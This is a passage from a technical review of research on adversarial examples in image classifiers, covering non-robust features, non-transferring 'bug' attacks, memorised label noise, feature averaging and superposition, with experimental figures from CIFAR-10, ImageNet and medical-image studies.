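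The most effective attack on this boundary moves an image along s. To move the image towards target class t, it adds εtu, where u is s scaled to length 1. The perturbation looks like noise because it is thousands of training images superimposed, but it contains a little of every image and its label.

A second network now trains on the images xₙ + εtₙu with labels tₙ. If the perturbed images are also nearly perpendicular, the same theorem applies, and the second network labels z by the sign of

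Σ μₙtₙ(xₙ + εtₙu)·z = Σ μₙtₙ(xₙ·z) + ε(Σ μₙ)(u·z),

where the μₙ are positive weights of its own. In the last term the target labels have disappeared, because tₙ² = 1. Each perturbation points towards its own label, so all of them teach the second network the same thing, and the term has the same sign as the first network's answer.

The other term comes from the photographs. Because their labels are random, the photographs' contributions mostly cancel, while those of the perturbations add up. For a test image that slightly resembles many training images, the perturbation term is larger by a factor of about √N, and the two networks make the same prediction. They can differ on an image that closely resembles a few training photographs and hardly resembles the rest, because the wrong labels on those few can determine the prediction. Similarly, in a linear score, thousands of aligned changes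 outweigh random ones, but that sum runs over pixels instead of training images.

When every label is swapped for the next class, as in the stricter experiment, the photographs' contributions no longer cancel. Kumano and colleagues could handle that case only by also assuming that standard classifiers rely mainly on non-robust features. Their main theorem therefore explains the random-target result better than the next-class result. The theorem also does not distinguish robust from non-robust features, so it explains why perturbations contain class information but not why that information is fragile.

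As stated, the condition that the images be nearly perpendicular implies that the training images are linearly independent. At most 3,072 images of CIFAR-10's size can be linearly independent, so the full training set of 50,000 cannot meet the condition. The condition also limits the attack to a budget that shrinks as the number of images grows, and the researchers acknowledge that the budgets used in practice are larger.

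*Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024) removes these restrictions by assuming a very wide hidden layer. Each weight in such a network changes very little during training, which makes the result easier to calculate. The theorem holds for any set of images and any budget, and for an attack that takes a single gradient step on the network itself. The perturbation is again a weighted sum of training images, plus a small remainder. Images that activate many of the same hidden units as the attacked image get larger weights.

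The theorem also covers a second network that trains on the perturbations alone. The two networks classify an image z the same way if simplified versions of their scores have the same sign at z and are both far enough from zero. The second condition is easier to meet with more training images and more pixels. But the theorem assumes that the signs agree, so it does not by itself guarantee good accuracy on photographs. The required width grows at least as fast as the square of the number of inputs. Ignoring constants and other factors, that would be more than nine million hidden units for CIFAR-10. In experiments on artificial Gaussian data, Kumano and colleagues found that about 100 were enough.

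### With no photograph underneath

The first of these theories predicts that learning is more reliable when the perturbations are added to random noise instead of photographs, because noise images are nearly perpendicular to one another and contain no misleading objects. Learning did become more reliable in a test on artificial data. A network trained on 10,000 perturbed noise images classified the original data with 63% accuracy when each image had 100 inputs and 99% when each had 10,000, although it was not trained on that data.

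Kumano and colleagues then ran the experiment on CIFAR-10 with WideResNets. They limited the perturbations by the ℓ2, ℓ∞ or ℓ0 norm. The ℓ0 limit restricts how many values may change, but not how much each one changes. Unlike Ilyas and colleagues, they drew the random targets only from the nine wrong classes.

| Type of budget | Photographs, random wrong class | Photographs, next class | Noise, random class |
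|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 77.1% | 42.8% | 10.2% |
| ℓ∞ | 77.2% | 51.5% | 9.74% |
| ℓ0 | 54.9% | 16.8% | 9.87% |

The next-class figure for ℓ2 is within a percentage point of the original 43.7%, a good independent replication. The random-target figure is nearly 14 points higher than the original, so it seems to depend more on the architecture and training settings. The network learned something even from changes to a few pixels, although in the next-class version these hardly overcame the misleading photographs.

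Every CIFAR-10 network trained on perturbed noise images did no better than chance. The same procedure with ℓ2 perturbations gave above-chance accuracy on MNIST (27.9%) and Fashion-MNIST (30.2%), so the method can work. These experiments give no evidence that a network can learn CIFAR-10 from perturbations alone, if "alone" means without an underlying photograph.

Kumano and colleagues suggest that noise is too different from photographs for a network to apply what it learns from one to the other. The first network may also be part of the problem. In the theory, its boundary is flat, so the best direction of attack is the same at every image. The gradient of a real CIFAR-10 network changes from one input to another, and at an image of pure noise it may carry little information about classes such as cats or ships. The standard-network version of the robust-feature procedure scored 45.60% instead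 of 87.68% when it started from noise, which fits either explanation.

### The same experiment on medical images

CIFAR-10 could be unusual, since its images are tiny and come from the internet. In *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the relabelling experiment on five datasets from MedMNIST, a collection of small medical images including tissue slides, chest X-rays, ultrasound and CT scans. They resized the images to 32 by 32 pixels, attacked a WideResNet-16-8 with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 and random target classes, and trained a new network on the relabelled adversarial images.

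The new networks beat guessing on all five datasets. Their balanced accuracy, which gives every class equal weight however many images it has, was 59.24% on PathMNIST, a set of tissue images, where guessing gives 11%. On PneumoniaMNIST it was 81.62%, where guessing gives 50%. The general result also held at a budget of 8/255. Mouton and colleagues attribute all of this accuracy to non-robust features, but they report results only for random targets, so robust features may have leaked into their datasets as they did into the CIFAR-10 set.

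They also compared ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones, which rely less on non-robust features. On PathMNIST, the ordinary network reached 88.55% accuracy and the adversarially trained one 76.08%. The order reversed when the researchers blurred the test images, changed their contrast, compressed them or made other non-adversarial changes. Average accuracy across these changes was 24.89% for the ordinary network and 45.78% for the adversarially trained one. The networks trained only on relabelled images generally dropped to slightly above chance. Except on PneumoniaMNIST, both these changes and adversarial attacks seem to have easily disrupted the patterns that raised accuracy on unaltered medical images.

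## Are some adversarial examples flaws of the network rather than signals in the data?

The relabelling experiments used PGD, so they show what PGD changes in an image, and another attack might change something else. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) used a different attack on CIFAR-10 networks to produce adversarial examples from which a new network learned nothing useful. He called these examples "bugs", meaning flaws of one classifier that reflect nothing in the data. He didn't dispute that PGD finds useful features, but argued that an attacker who looks for bugs can find plenty of them too.

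### Fooling one network and no other

When PGD turns a dog into an airplane, it may make the picture a little bluer, because airplanes usually appear against a blue background. Blueness is a real signal, and other networks will have learned it too. Nakkiran suspected that the rest of the change exploits quirks of the network under attack. To isolate those quirks, he trained ten more ResNet-18s from different random starting weights and searched for a change that lowers

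L(f, x, t) + (1/10) Σ L(fᵢ, x, y).

Here f is the network under attack, t is the target class, y is the correct label, and f₁ to f₁₀ are the other ten networks. The first term favours changes that make f classify the image as "airplane". The second favours changes that leave the other ten assigning high probability to "dog", so it works against any change that would make them all predict "airplane".

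Nakkiran perturbed each image in ten steps, within an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 or an ℓ2 limit of 2.5, five times the usual ℓ2 limit. He tested the perturbed images on a newly trained ResNet-18 not used in the attack, and counted a transfer only when that network predicted the target class. He then repeated the next-class experiment, in which a new network trains on frogs perturbed towards "horse" and labelled "horse".

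| Attack | Success on its own network | Transfer to a new network | Retrained network, true labels | Retrained network, shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ∞ | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ∞ | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, ℓ2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

His attack works almost as often as PGD, but its examples fool few other networks. A network trained on these examples, with the frog pictures labeled "horse", learns to classify frogs as horses, as a person would after seeing the same pictures and labels.

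The 2.5% may understate how well these perturbations predict the target class. The second term lowers the other networks' loss on the correct label, so it may strengthen frog-like patterns in a frog image labelled "horse" and mislead the new network further. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment with random target classes as well. With random targets, frog-like patterns aren't consistently paired with any one wrong class. The new network scored 11.3%, barely above guessing, compared with 62.0% for ordinary PGD perturbations, so Nakkiran's perturbations seem to contain almost nothing that predicts the target class.

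### Black squares and white squares

Nakkiran also invented a task whose data, he argued, contain no fragile signal. Each image is the size of a CIFAR-10 image. Every pixel is −1 (black) in one class and +1 (white) in the other, plus random noise of up to 0.1. A classifier that adds up the pixels is always right, even after any ℓ∞ change of up to 0.9.

He then gave 10% of the images the wrong label and trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 images from the full set until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 per pixel, little more than one brightness level, was enough to flip the network's answer on almost every test image.

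The network becomes vulnerable only when the data has both pixel noise and label noise. Without pixel noise, all the white squares would be identical, and no network could label some of them "black". Pixel noise lets the network pick out each mislabelled square by its tiny irregularities, but its output then has to change sharply over tiny distances. The network was robust when Nakkiran stopped training after one pass through the data, before it had fitted the wrong labels. Tanay and Griffin had seen something similar in their black-and-white problem, where a linear classifier became vulnerable once they forced it to fit a few images of pure noise.

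Nakkiran acknowledged that the squares must have non-robust features under the definition of Ilyas and colleagues, and considered the definition vacuous for that reason. For any robust feature, such as average brightness, one can define a second function that equals it on every image the task can produce but has the opposite sign everywhere else. The second function predicts the label just as well, yet a small change to the image can reverse its sign. Since this works for any dataset, the definition doesn't distinguish one dataset from another unless it also limits which functions a classifier might learn.

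### Two worlds at once

The original team described two possible worlds. In World 1, networks are sensitive to directions that don't help classify images, so better training might make adversarial examples disappear. In World 2, adversarial examples reverse patterns that do help. Nakkiran answered that both descriptions are true of CIFAR-10 networks.

Engstrom and colleagues accepted this. They called the squares a neat demonstration of how overfitting can cause vulnerability, and noted that the networks stay robust on them without label noise or overfitting. Such bugs are compatible with their restated claim that adversarial examples "will not just go away as we fix bugs in our models", since the examples that rely on useful features would remain.

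Nakkiran and Engstrom and colleagues disagreed about how much of an ordinary PGD perturbation consists of features. Nakkiran had described features as leaking into the attack. Engstrom and colleagues replied that if the leak were small, a new network would rely mainly on the visible objects, but their next-class network matched the true labels far more often than the shifted ones (43.7% against 16.2%). In Nakkiran's own PGD experiments, the network matched the true labels slightly more often than the shifted ones with the ℓ2 budget, but clearly less often with the ℓ∞ budget. He used ten attack steps where the original experiment used 100, which may have left the features weaker.

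The non-transferring examples also supported part of Ilyas and colleagues' original account, that attacks transfer because different networks learn the same non-robust features. If so, a new network should learn little from examples that don't transfer, and that is what happened. Engstrom and colleagues had earlier plotted how well networks learn from the relabelled images against how easily attacks transfer to those networks, and Nakkiran's dataset fell on the trend line.

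Nakkiran pointed out a way to misuse the features. Someone could perturb every CIFAR-10 training image towards the next class, within an ℓ2 distance of 0.5, but leave the labels correct. By the symmetry of the labels, a network trained on these images should assign 43.7% of ordinary test images to the class before the true one, for example by labelling cats as birds and dogs as deer.

### Memorised mistakes

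Label errors like those deliberately put in the squares also occur by accident in real datasets. In *How benign is benign overfitting?*, Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020) found mislabelled pictures in the CIFAR-10 training set. Standard networks fit such errors and still do well on test images, which researchers call benign overfitting. Sanyal and colleagues argued that fitting these errors does more harm to accuracy when the test images are adversarially perturbed.

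Suppose the images of each class form small clusters, each inside a ball of radius ρ. With enough training images, every cluster will contain at least one mislabelled image. A classifier that fits every training label gives the wrong answer on that image. Every other image in the cluster is within 2ρ of it, so an attacker can cause an error by changing any of them by at most 2ρ. Test accuracy need not fall, because the region of wrong answers around each mislabelled image can be tiny.

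To test this, they made 4,000 noisy copies of one handwritten 0 and one handwritten 1 and reversed some of the labels. When the pixel noise was too weak for the network to tell copies apart, it could not fit the wrong labels, and it remained robust. With strong pixel noise, it fitted all the wrong labels. Its test error then stayed near zero over a range of label error rates, while its error under PGD rose sharply. In the network's last-layer features, most of the adversarial examples lay close to mislabelled training images from the same true class.

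Adversarially trained networks did not fit any of the CIFAR-10 label errors that the researchers had identified. In another test, the researchers gave random labels to 15% of MNIST. An adversarially trained network got 997 training digits wrong, and 994 of those had random labels. But if they used all 60,000 training digits, about 8,100 labels were wrong, so the network still fitted most of the errors.

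Adversarially trained networks also failed to fit unusual but correctly labelled pictures, such as a rare kind of cat, and then misclassified similar pictures in the test set. When training used attacks of ℓ2 length 1.0, accuracy on the unmodified training images fell from 99.98% to 86.03%, and test accuracy fell from 95.25% to 81.62%. Some of this loss may come from failing to memorise rare examples, although Tsipras and colleagues had attributed such losses to giving up useful fragile features.

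Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A Law of Adversarial Risk, Interpolation, and Label Noise*, removed the assumption about clusters. Take any bounded region that contains a share μ of all images, and let N be the number of balls of radius ρ/2 needed to cover it. If a share η of the labels is wrong at random and the training set has at least

m = (8N / μη) · ln(2N/δ)

images, then with probability 1 − δ, *every* classifier that fits all the labels is vulnerable, within a budget of ρ, on at least μ/4 of images.

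The theorem is very general, but N grows exponentially with the number of pixels. For MNIST with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2, Paleka and Sanyal estimated that the number of training images, m, would have to exceed 10⁷⁸⁴, although experiments show the effect with 50,000. No proof could lower the requirement much for all classifiers and all data, because they constructed a high-dimensional dataset on which some classifier fits every wrong label and stays robust, even when the training set grows exponentially with dimension. The damage in practice must therefore depend on how neural networks fit a wrong label. A network may give the wrong answer in a narrow region among the real images but in a much wider region just outside them, where no training image constrains it.

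Paleka and Sanyal proved that random label errors do nearly as much harm as errors placed by an attacker, given twice the perturbation budget and a somewhat larger training set. Human errors do much less harm. They trained ResNet-34s on CIFAR-10 with labels chosen by a majority vote of three annotators, about 9% of which were wrong. These networks were almost as robust to PGD as networks trained on the original labels, while the same rate of random errors made networks clearly less robust. The pictures people mislabel tend to be unusual ones with few close neighbours, so mislabelling one makes few other images vulnerable.

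Memorised label errors are a proven cause of vulnerability, but probably a minor one for ordinary CIFAR-10 networks. If a 9% rate of human error barely changes robustness, the mistakes in the original labels can't explain why networks with standard training have almost no accuracy under attack. Sanyal and colleagues also concluded that removing label noise would not by itself make a network robust.

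### How common are bugs?

Crawford and colleagues developed a measure of how far a given adversarial example relies on features that other networks share. They train four more networks with the same architecture and training procedure as the target, but with different random starting weights. They average the four networks' output probabilities on the original image, do the same for the adversarial version, and compute

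JS_Δ = (distance between the two averages) / (typical distance between ordinary images of the two classes).

The distance is the Jensen–Shannon distance between two probability distributions. For example, the target network might classify an altered frog image as a horse. A score near 1 means that the other networks' outputs for the altered image differ from their outputs for the original frog about as much as their outputs for a real horse do. A score near 0 means that their outputs have hardly changed, so the example is a bug of the target network.

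The researchers attacked ResNet-50s on CIFAR-10 with 100 steps of PGD. The table gives the percentage of successful adversarial examples with a score below 0.10. SAM (sharpness-aware minimisation) is a training method that keeps the loss low even when the network's weights change slightly.

| ℓ∞ budget | Standard training | SAM | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% | – |
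| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | – | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | – | 3.5% |

Most of the examples that fool a standard network are bugs at a budget of one brightness level (1/255), but almost none are at the usual 8/255. These proportions depend on which examples PGD finds. Bugs are still available to an attacker at the larger budget, since any bug within 1/255 of an image is also within 8/255. Nakkiran's attack succeeded on 98.6% of images at 8/255 with examples that hardly transfer. Crawford and colleagues suggest that PGD mostly finds features at larger budgets because predictive patterns shape the loss throughout training, so the gradient tends to follow them.

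Bugs and feature-based examples also respond differently to random flips, crops, small rotations and colour shifts, the kinds of changes used in training. Ordinary PGD examples with a budget of 16/255 kept their target label 95.1% of the time after such a change. Non-transferring examples kept it only 3.9% of the time, and the network usually went back to the correct label.

Training with SAM made bugs much rarer without making the shared features more robust, which is further evidence that these are two separate weaknesses. The smallest ℓ∞ change that altered the shared features was 0.013 on average, the same as with standard training. Adversarial training raised it to 0.051.

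A high score on this measure for a single image doesn't prove that the attack used a useful feature. If every ResNet-50 trained in the same way has the same flaw, examples that exploit it will score highly even if the pattern involved predicts nothing. The retraining results make this unlikely as a general explanation, since networks do learn from examples that transfer. Crawford and colleagues expect most examples to fall somewhere between the two types.

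### Fragile features in the "robust" dataset

Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt CIFAR-10 from an adversarially trained network's features, and standard training on the rebuilt images produced a partly robust network. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, tested that robustness with AutoAttack. Their version of the network had 18.93% robust accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, not far below the original 21.85%. It had about 12% under ℓ∞ changes of up to 4/255, a harder test because these changes can have an ℓ2 length of 0.87. Without random flips and crops during training, robust accuracy at the ℓ2 budget was only 8.24%.

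Li and colleagues concluded that robust features alone don't make a network robust, so some of the vulnerability must come from the network. Crawford and colleagues tested whether bugs were the cause, using a network trained on their own robust dataset. At 8/255, its robust accuracy was 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained network. If bugs explained that gap, most successful attacks should have scored near zero, but only 9.6% scored below 0.10. The rest also changed the answers of other networks trained on the same dataset.

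They rebuilt CIFAR-10 a second time, using the features of the network trained on the robust dataset. The new images looked much like the original photographs, as they do when the features come from a standard network, so the robust dataset evidently still contains non-robust features. Crawford and colleagues suggest that robust features can be made up of many fragile ones, which is consistent with the overlap that Springer and colleagues had measured. Standard training on the rebuilt images can then pick out the fragile components. This result undermines the idea that the first rebuilding step cleanly separates robust from non-robust features, but it supports the larger claim that standard networks use fragile patterns wherever these predict the label.

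### Useful for what?

Li and colleagues also questioned whether non-robust features deserve to be called useful. A network can learn to associate a meaningless mark with a class if someone adds the mark to that class's training images. A truly useful feature, they argued, should help under other kinds of training too. They tried three kinds that use no labels:

- contrastive learning, which gives altered copies of the same picture similar representations;
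- masked image modelling, which fills in hidden patches;
- diffusion, which removes added noise.

After each, they trained a linear classifier on the network's internal representation and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method reached with ordinary images. On CIFAR-10, contrastive learning scored 0.791 with the robust dataset and 0.433 with the non-robust one. The lowest scores across all four methods, including supervised learning, were 0.791 with the robust dataset and 0.307 with the non-robust one. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, non-robust features scored 0.645 under supervised learning but 0.074 under contrastive learning.

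Attacks also transferred poorly between networks trained in different ways. Adversarial examples made for one supervised network fooled supervised networks with other architectures, but seldom fooled a contrastive network, even one with the same architecture. Li and colleagues therefore described non-robust features as shortcuts specific to one kind of training.

A defender of the feature account can reply that the CIFAR-10 scores are low but not negligible, since a method with 80% accuracy on ordinary images would score only 0.125 by guessing. More importantly, Ilyas and colleagues defined usefulness as correlation with the label, and these methods learn the representation without labels. A change of ℓ2 length 0.5 makes little difference to filling in a missing patch, so training on that task does little to make a network represent the change, however well the change predicts "horse".

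The other methods also have fragile features. Li and colleagues altered noise images until a contrastive network gave them nearly the same representations as real photographs. New contrastive training on these noise-like images gave 60.02% accuracy, while supervised training on them gave 18.71%. Poor transfer also partly reflects the design of the attack. With a budget of 4/255, an attack on the full contrastive loss lowered classification accuracy only from 78.51% to 70.31%. A simpler attack, which pushed the image's representation away from its original value, lowered it to 33.20%, and an attack on the classification loss lowered it to 0.78%.

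These replies uphold the claim that fragile patterns in the data help to predict the labels. They give less support to the idea that such patterns are available to any learner. Robust features helped under every kind of training that Li and colleagues tried, whereas the usefulness of the fragile ones depended on what the network was trained to do.

### Ordinary photographs that mislead

Non-robust features can also cause errors without an attack. *Natural Jammers* compares a standard ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one on the 50,000 unmodified validation images of ImageNet. The standard network misclassified 2,140 images, or 4.28% of the set, that the robust network classified correctly. The study attributes these errors to fine detail that contradicts the visible object, and calls such detail a natural jammer.

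Removing the finest detail from these images corrected 31.8% of the standard network's errors. But when the researchers transplanted that detail onto images that both networks classified correctly, the standard network gave the original wrong answer only 0.17% of the time. They concluded that the detail causes errors only in combination with the layout of the image it came from.

Some of this may simply reflect how the images were selected. Any set of images chosen because a network misclassifies them will include many near its decision boundary, and almost any slight change will correct some of those. Cropping 2% from the edges removed 738 of the 2,140 images from the set and added 873 others. Different architectures also produced largely different sets. Both results are roughly what we would expect from borderline images. Running the same comparison on two standard networks with different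 starting weights would show how much of the disagreement is related to robustness.

Even if the jammers are real, they are compatible with the feature account, because a useful feature predicts the label only on average. The standard network was right and the robust one wrong on 5,002 of the same images, more than twice as many as the reverse. Overall, the standard network was 5.7 percentage points more accurate, as we would expect if its fragile features help classification more often than they harm it.

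## Why would training settle on fragile features?

Neither the linear nor the feature explanation fully accounts for why standard training settles on a fragile classifier even when an equally accurate, robust one exists, as in the two-coordinate example of Ilyas and colleagues. Researchers have looked for the missing cause in how gradient descent learns, the limited room inside a network, the regions of image space that contain no photographs, and the size of the training set.

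### Many clusters, one average

A class usually contains several kinds of picture, such as close-ups of dogs' faces and whole dogs on grass. *Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) argues that gradient descent blends these kinds into a single pattern, which is easier to attack than the separate patterns.

Suppose images have 100 input values and fall into 100 tight clusters, 50 per class. The centre of each cluster has a 1 in its own position and 0 everywhere else. An averaging classifier adds up the first 50 values and subtracts the last 50, so every centre in the first class scores 1. An attacker can bring that score to zero with a change of ℓ2 length only 0.1, by lowering each of the first 50 values by 0.01 and raising each of the last 50 by 0.01.

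A decoupled classifier instead has one unit per cluster. Each unit outputs the amount by which its input value exceeds 0.3, and the classifier picks the class whose units have the larger total. Spreading tiny changes over all 100 values has almost no effect. The smallest successful attack lowers one value from 1 to 0.5 and raises another from 0 to 0.5, a change of length 0.71. That is half the distance between two centres, so no classifier could be more robust at both.

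Li and colleagues proved that gradient descent finds the averaging classifier. Their data have k clusters with perpendicular centres of length √d, where d is the number of input values, and random noise with a variance of 1 is added to each value. They trained a ReLU network with one hidden layer, starting from very small weights and keeping the output weights fixed. The weights of each hidden unit approached a multiple of the sum of all the cluster centres in one class. The trained network labels nearly every unaltered input correctly, but changes with a length of order √(d/k) can make it mislabel almost every one. A decoupled network could withstand changes of order √d, which are larger by a factor of about √k.

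Training may settle on fragile features because of how it starts. While all the weights are close to zero, every training image changes a unit's weights by about the same amount, so the weights grow towards all the clusters of the unit's class at once. The sum of these cluster directions already classifies the images correctly, so the loss becomes small before any unit has to specialise in one cluster.

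When Li and colleagues gave each cluster its own label, gradient descent assigned each unit to one cluster, and the resulting two-class classifier withstood changes of order √d. Finer labels don't guarantee this robustness, because they also constructed an accurate but fragile network for the same labels, although gradient descent doesn't arrive at it.

They tested the idea on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18s. They merged the first five classes into one and the last five into another, then trained one network on the two merged labels and another on the original ten. To compare the networks on the two-label task, they added up the ten-class network's scores within each group of five. The ten-class network had higher robust accuracy under ℓ2 PGD attacks than the two-class network. In another test, they attached new final layers to a trained ResNet-18. The weights for each label aligned about equally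 with all five classes in a group when there were two labels, but mostly with one class when there were ten.

An ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier learns from ten labels and still fails on nearly every attacked image, so averaging across classes can't be the main cause. The averaging would have to happen within classes, among types of cat or parts of a truck, and the researchers offer that only as a conjecture. Their theorem also requires the number of input dimensions, d, to be at least of order k¹⁰, where k is the number of clusters. With the constant set to 1, CIFAR-10's 3,072 inputs would allow only two clusters, although a simulation with ten clusters in 3,072 dimensions behaved as predicted.

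The averaging may also depend on the optimiser. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) compares plain gradient descent with Adam, a variant that adapts the step size for each weight, on another arrangement of clusters. Gradient descent learned a linear classifier whose boundary lay closer to the data than necessary, while Adam learned a nonlinear classifier closer to the best possible one. The paper is about misleading features and shifts in the data rather than attacks.

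Feature averaging gives a cause for the near-linearity that the linear explanation relies on. The attack on the averaging classifier uses the same εmn sum, and the theorem explains why gradient descent reaches a nearly linear classifier rather than a robust nonlinear one. Feature averaging fits the non-robust feature explanation less well. The average is a useful, non-robust feature by the definition of Ilyas and colleagues, but each cluster's own direction is robust, so the fragility comes from training and the data don't require it.

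### Two features in one plane

A network layer represents an image as a list of numbers, which we can picture as a point in a space with one dimension per number. Many researchers think features correspond to directions in this space. If a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, the directions can't all be perpendicular, so the features overlap, which is called superposition.

Take a plane in which "fur" points along (1, 0) and "grass" lies at 60 degrees to it. The next layer measures fur by projecting the point onto the fur direction. An image with no fur and a grass strength of 0.4 then gives a fur reading of 0.4 × cos 60°, or 0.2. This false reading is interference. In general, if feature i has strength aᵢ and direction vᵢ, the reading for feature j is

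aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vⱼ·vᵢ), summed over every other feature i.

Two features don't interfere if they are at right angles, but a third feature in the same plane must overlap with at least one of them. Networks can tolerate this overlap because most features are absent from any one image, and a negative bias can cancel small false readings. But an attacker can activate features in combinations that photographs never contain. If 100 features each overlap with "fur" by 0.1, raising each by 0.05 adds 0.5 to the fur reading.

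This is the same sum as in the linear explanation, with overlaps in place of weights. It suggests why a trained classifier's weights would line up so poorly with the images, a question that Tanay and Griffin's objection left open. The network may have had to store "fur" in a direction shared with many unrelated things. The perturbation would then look like noise because it consists of many small, unrelated changes.

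The arrangement of the features matters as well as their number. Suppose classes 1 and 2 lie along the two axes of a plane. An attack from class 1 to class 2 moves the point along (−1, 1). This does not change the evidence for a third class at 45 degrees, midway between the others, but if the third class is at −45 degrees, the best attack strongly reduces the evidence for it. Networks with these two arrangements have the same number of features and dimensions but require different perturbations.

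### Evidence from toy networks and ResNets

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) trained 30 small networks to compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. Such networks store more features when each appears rarely, so they could control superposition by changing how often the features appeared. They attacked each network with a single gradient step 10% as long as the average input. Vulnerability rose with the number of features per dimension, except for a dip where the networks stored features in opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension. In one comparison, features overlapped about twice as much on average in the standard network as in the robust one.

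These networks have no classes, so a successful attack only makes the reconstruction worse. Gorton and Lewis also studied real classifiers, convolutional ResNet-18s, but these were trained on ImageNet rather than CIFAR-10. Nobody can count such a network's features directly, so they trained sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct a layer's activations from a few directions at a time, chosen from a large learned set. With the same number of active directions, the reconstruction error was lower for adversarially trained networks. That suggests their features overlap less, though it could also mean that their activations are simpler in some other way. In the last stage of the network, PGD examples activated 2.8 times as many directions as clean images did, while FGSM examples activated hardly any more than clean images.

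*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) reports a conflicting result for ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training barely changed the estimated number of features in networks a quarter of the usual width but greatly increased it in networks twice the usual width. On MNIST, it reduced the number in narrow single-layer networks and increased it in wide ones. If adversarial training worked mainly by reducing superposition, we would not expect wide CIFAR-10 networks to gain features. These estimates are also indirect, so neither study settles the question for convolutional networks.

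Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, asked which features adversarial training removes in the toy networks. He multiplied the values of 30 features by 6 and called them robust, then multiplied the other 70 by 0.2 and called them non-robust. Adversarial training dropped exactly those 70 at each of the four sparsity levels he tried, while standard training kept all 100 at two of these levels. In his account, non-robust features increase superposition by giving a network more to store, and adversarial training reduces it by discarding them.

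The data nearly guaranteed that result. The attacks had a length of roughly 1, while a weak feature never exceeded 0.2, so an attack could easily overwhelm it. Leaving out a weak feature also increased the squared-error loss about 900 times less than leaving out a strong one. Elimadi also chose sparsity levels at which adversarial training was already known to drop more features. The experiment shows that the feature account and superposition are compatible, but it involves no images, labels or convolutional networks.

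### Narrowing the last layer of a CIFAR-10 classifier

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) used an artificial task in which each input value is evidence for one class, and the correct label is the class with the most evidence. They could therefore check that an attack had fooled the network without changing the correct label. When the network had as many internal dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. With only two dimensions, robust accuracy fell from 98.7% for two classes to 11.1% for eight.

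PGD's perturbations pointed almost exactly in the direction that the overlaps predict, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 or more. When correlations in the data forced separately trained networks into nearly the same arrangement of features, 98% of attacks transferred between them, compared with 5% when the inputs were uncorrelated. The researchers concluded that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary.

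They then trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer just before the ten class scores. For each successful attack, they measured how strongly the perturbation pushed towards each class and compared this with the push predicted from the overlaps between class directions. They left out the original and target classes, since those would agree automatically. They repeated the comparison on ResNet-50s, so this part of the evidence does cover convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. The accuracies in the table are for the transformers, with an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255.

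| Width of the narrow layer | Average overlap (transformer) | Correlation with predicted pushes (transformer) | Correlation with predicted pushes (ResNet-50) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 0.46 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

The overlaps predict the side effects of an attack well when the layer is narrow. Some of that agreement follows from the design, because two numbers then determine all ten scores, so an attack can't raise one score without moving the others in a fixed pattern. Strong weight decay had a similar effect in transformers without a narrow layer. It reduced the number of dimensions they effectively used from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

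The last column is harder to reconcile with superposition as the main cause. Average overlap falls by four-fifths from the top row to the bottom, but robust accuracy hardly changes. Of the images that the transformer labels correctly without an attack, the narrowest network still labels about 20% correctly under attack, and the widest 15%. Stevinson and colleagues cite these figures as evidence that low capacity doesn't explain the vulnerability, but the figures are equally good evidence that overlap between the class directions doesn't explain how vulnerable a CIFAR-10 network is. They trained these networks with a version of Adam, so using that optimiser doesn't make a network robust either.

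A standard ResNet-18 has 512 dimensions in its last layer, far more than it needs for ten classes. Any harmful superposition in a CIFAR-10 network would therefore probably involve smaller features in earlier layers, where nobody has a list of the features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, similarly argues that the comparison with overlaps in the final layer doesn't establish that superposition causes the vulnerability.

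Superposition mostly complements the linear explanation by offering a possible mechanism for why certain directions are so sensitive. It partly competes with the non-robust feature explanation, because Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on how each stores it. Gorton and Lewis suggest that networks can learn from mislabelled adversarial images because the perturbations activate combinations of features that are useful in themselves, but they didn't test this.

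### Almost every direction leads to "cat"

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) defined a class's perceptual manifold as all images to which a network gives that class a probability above 0.9, including images that mean nothing to a person. To sample it, they started from random noise and followed the gradient that raises the probability of the class, keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1, until the probability passed 0.9.

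They estimated the dimension of this set in two ways. The participation ratio is

(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_D²),

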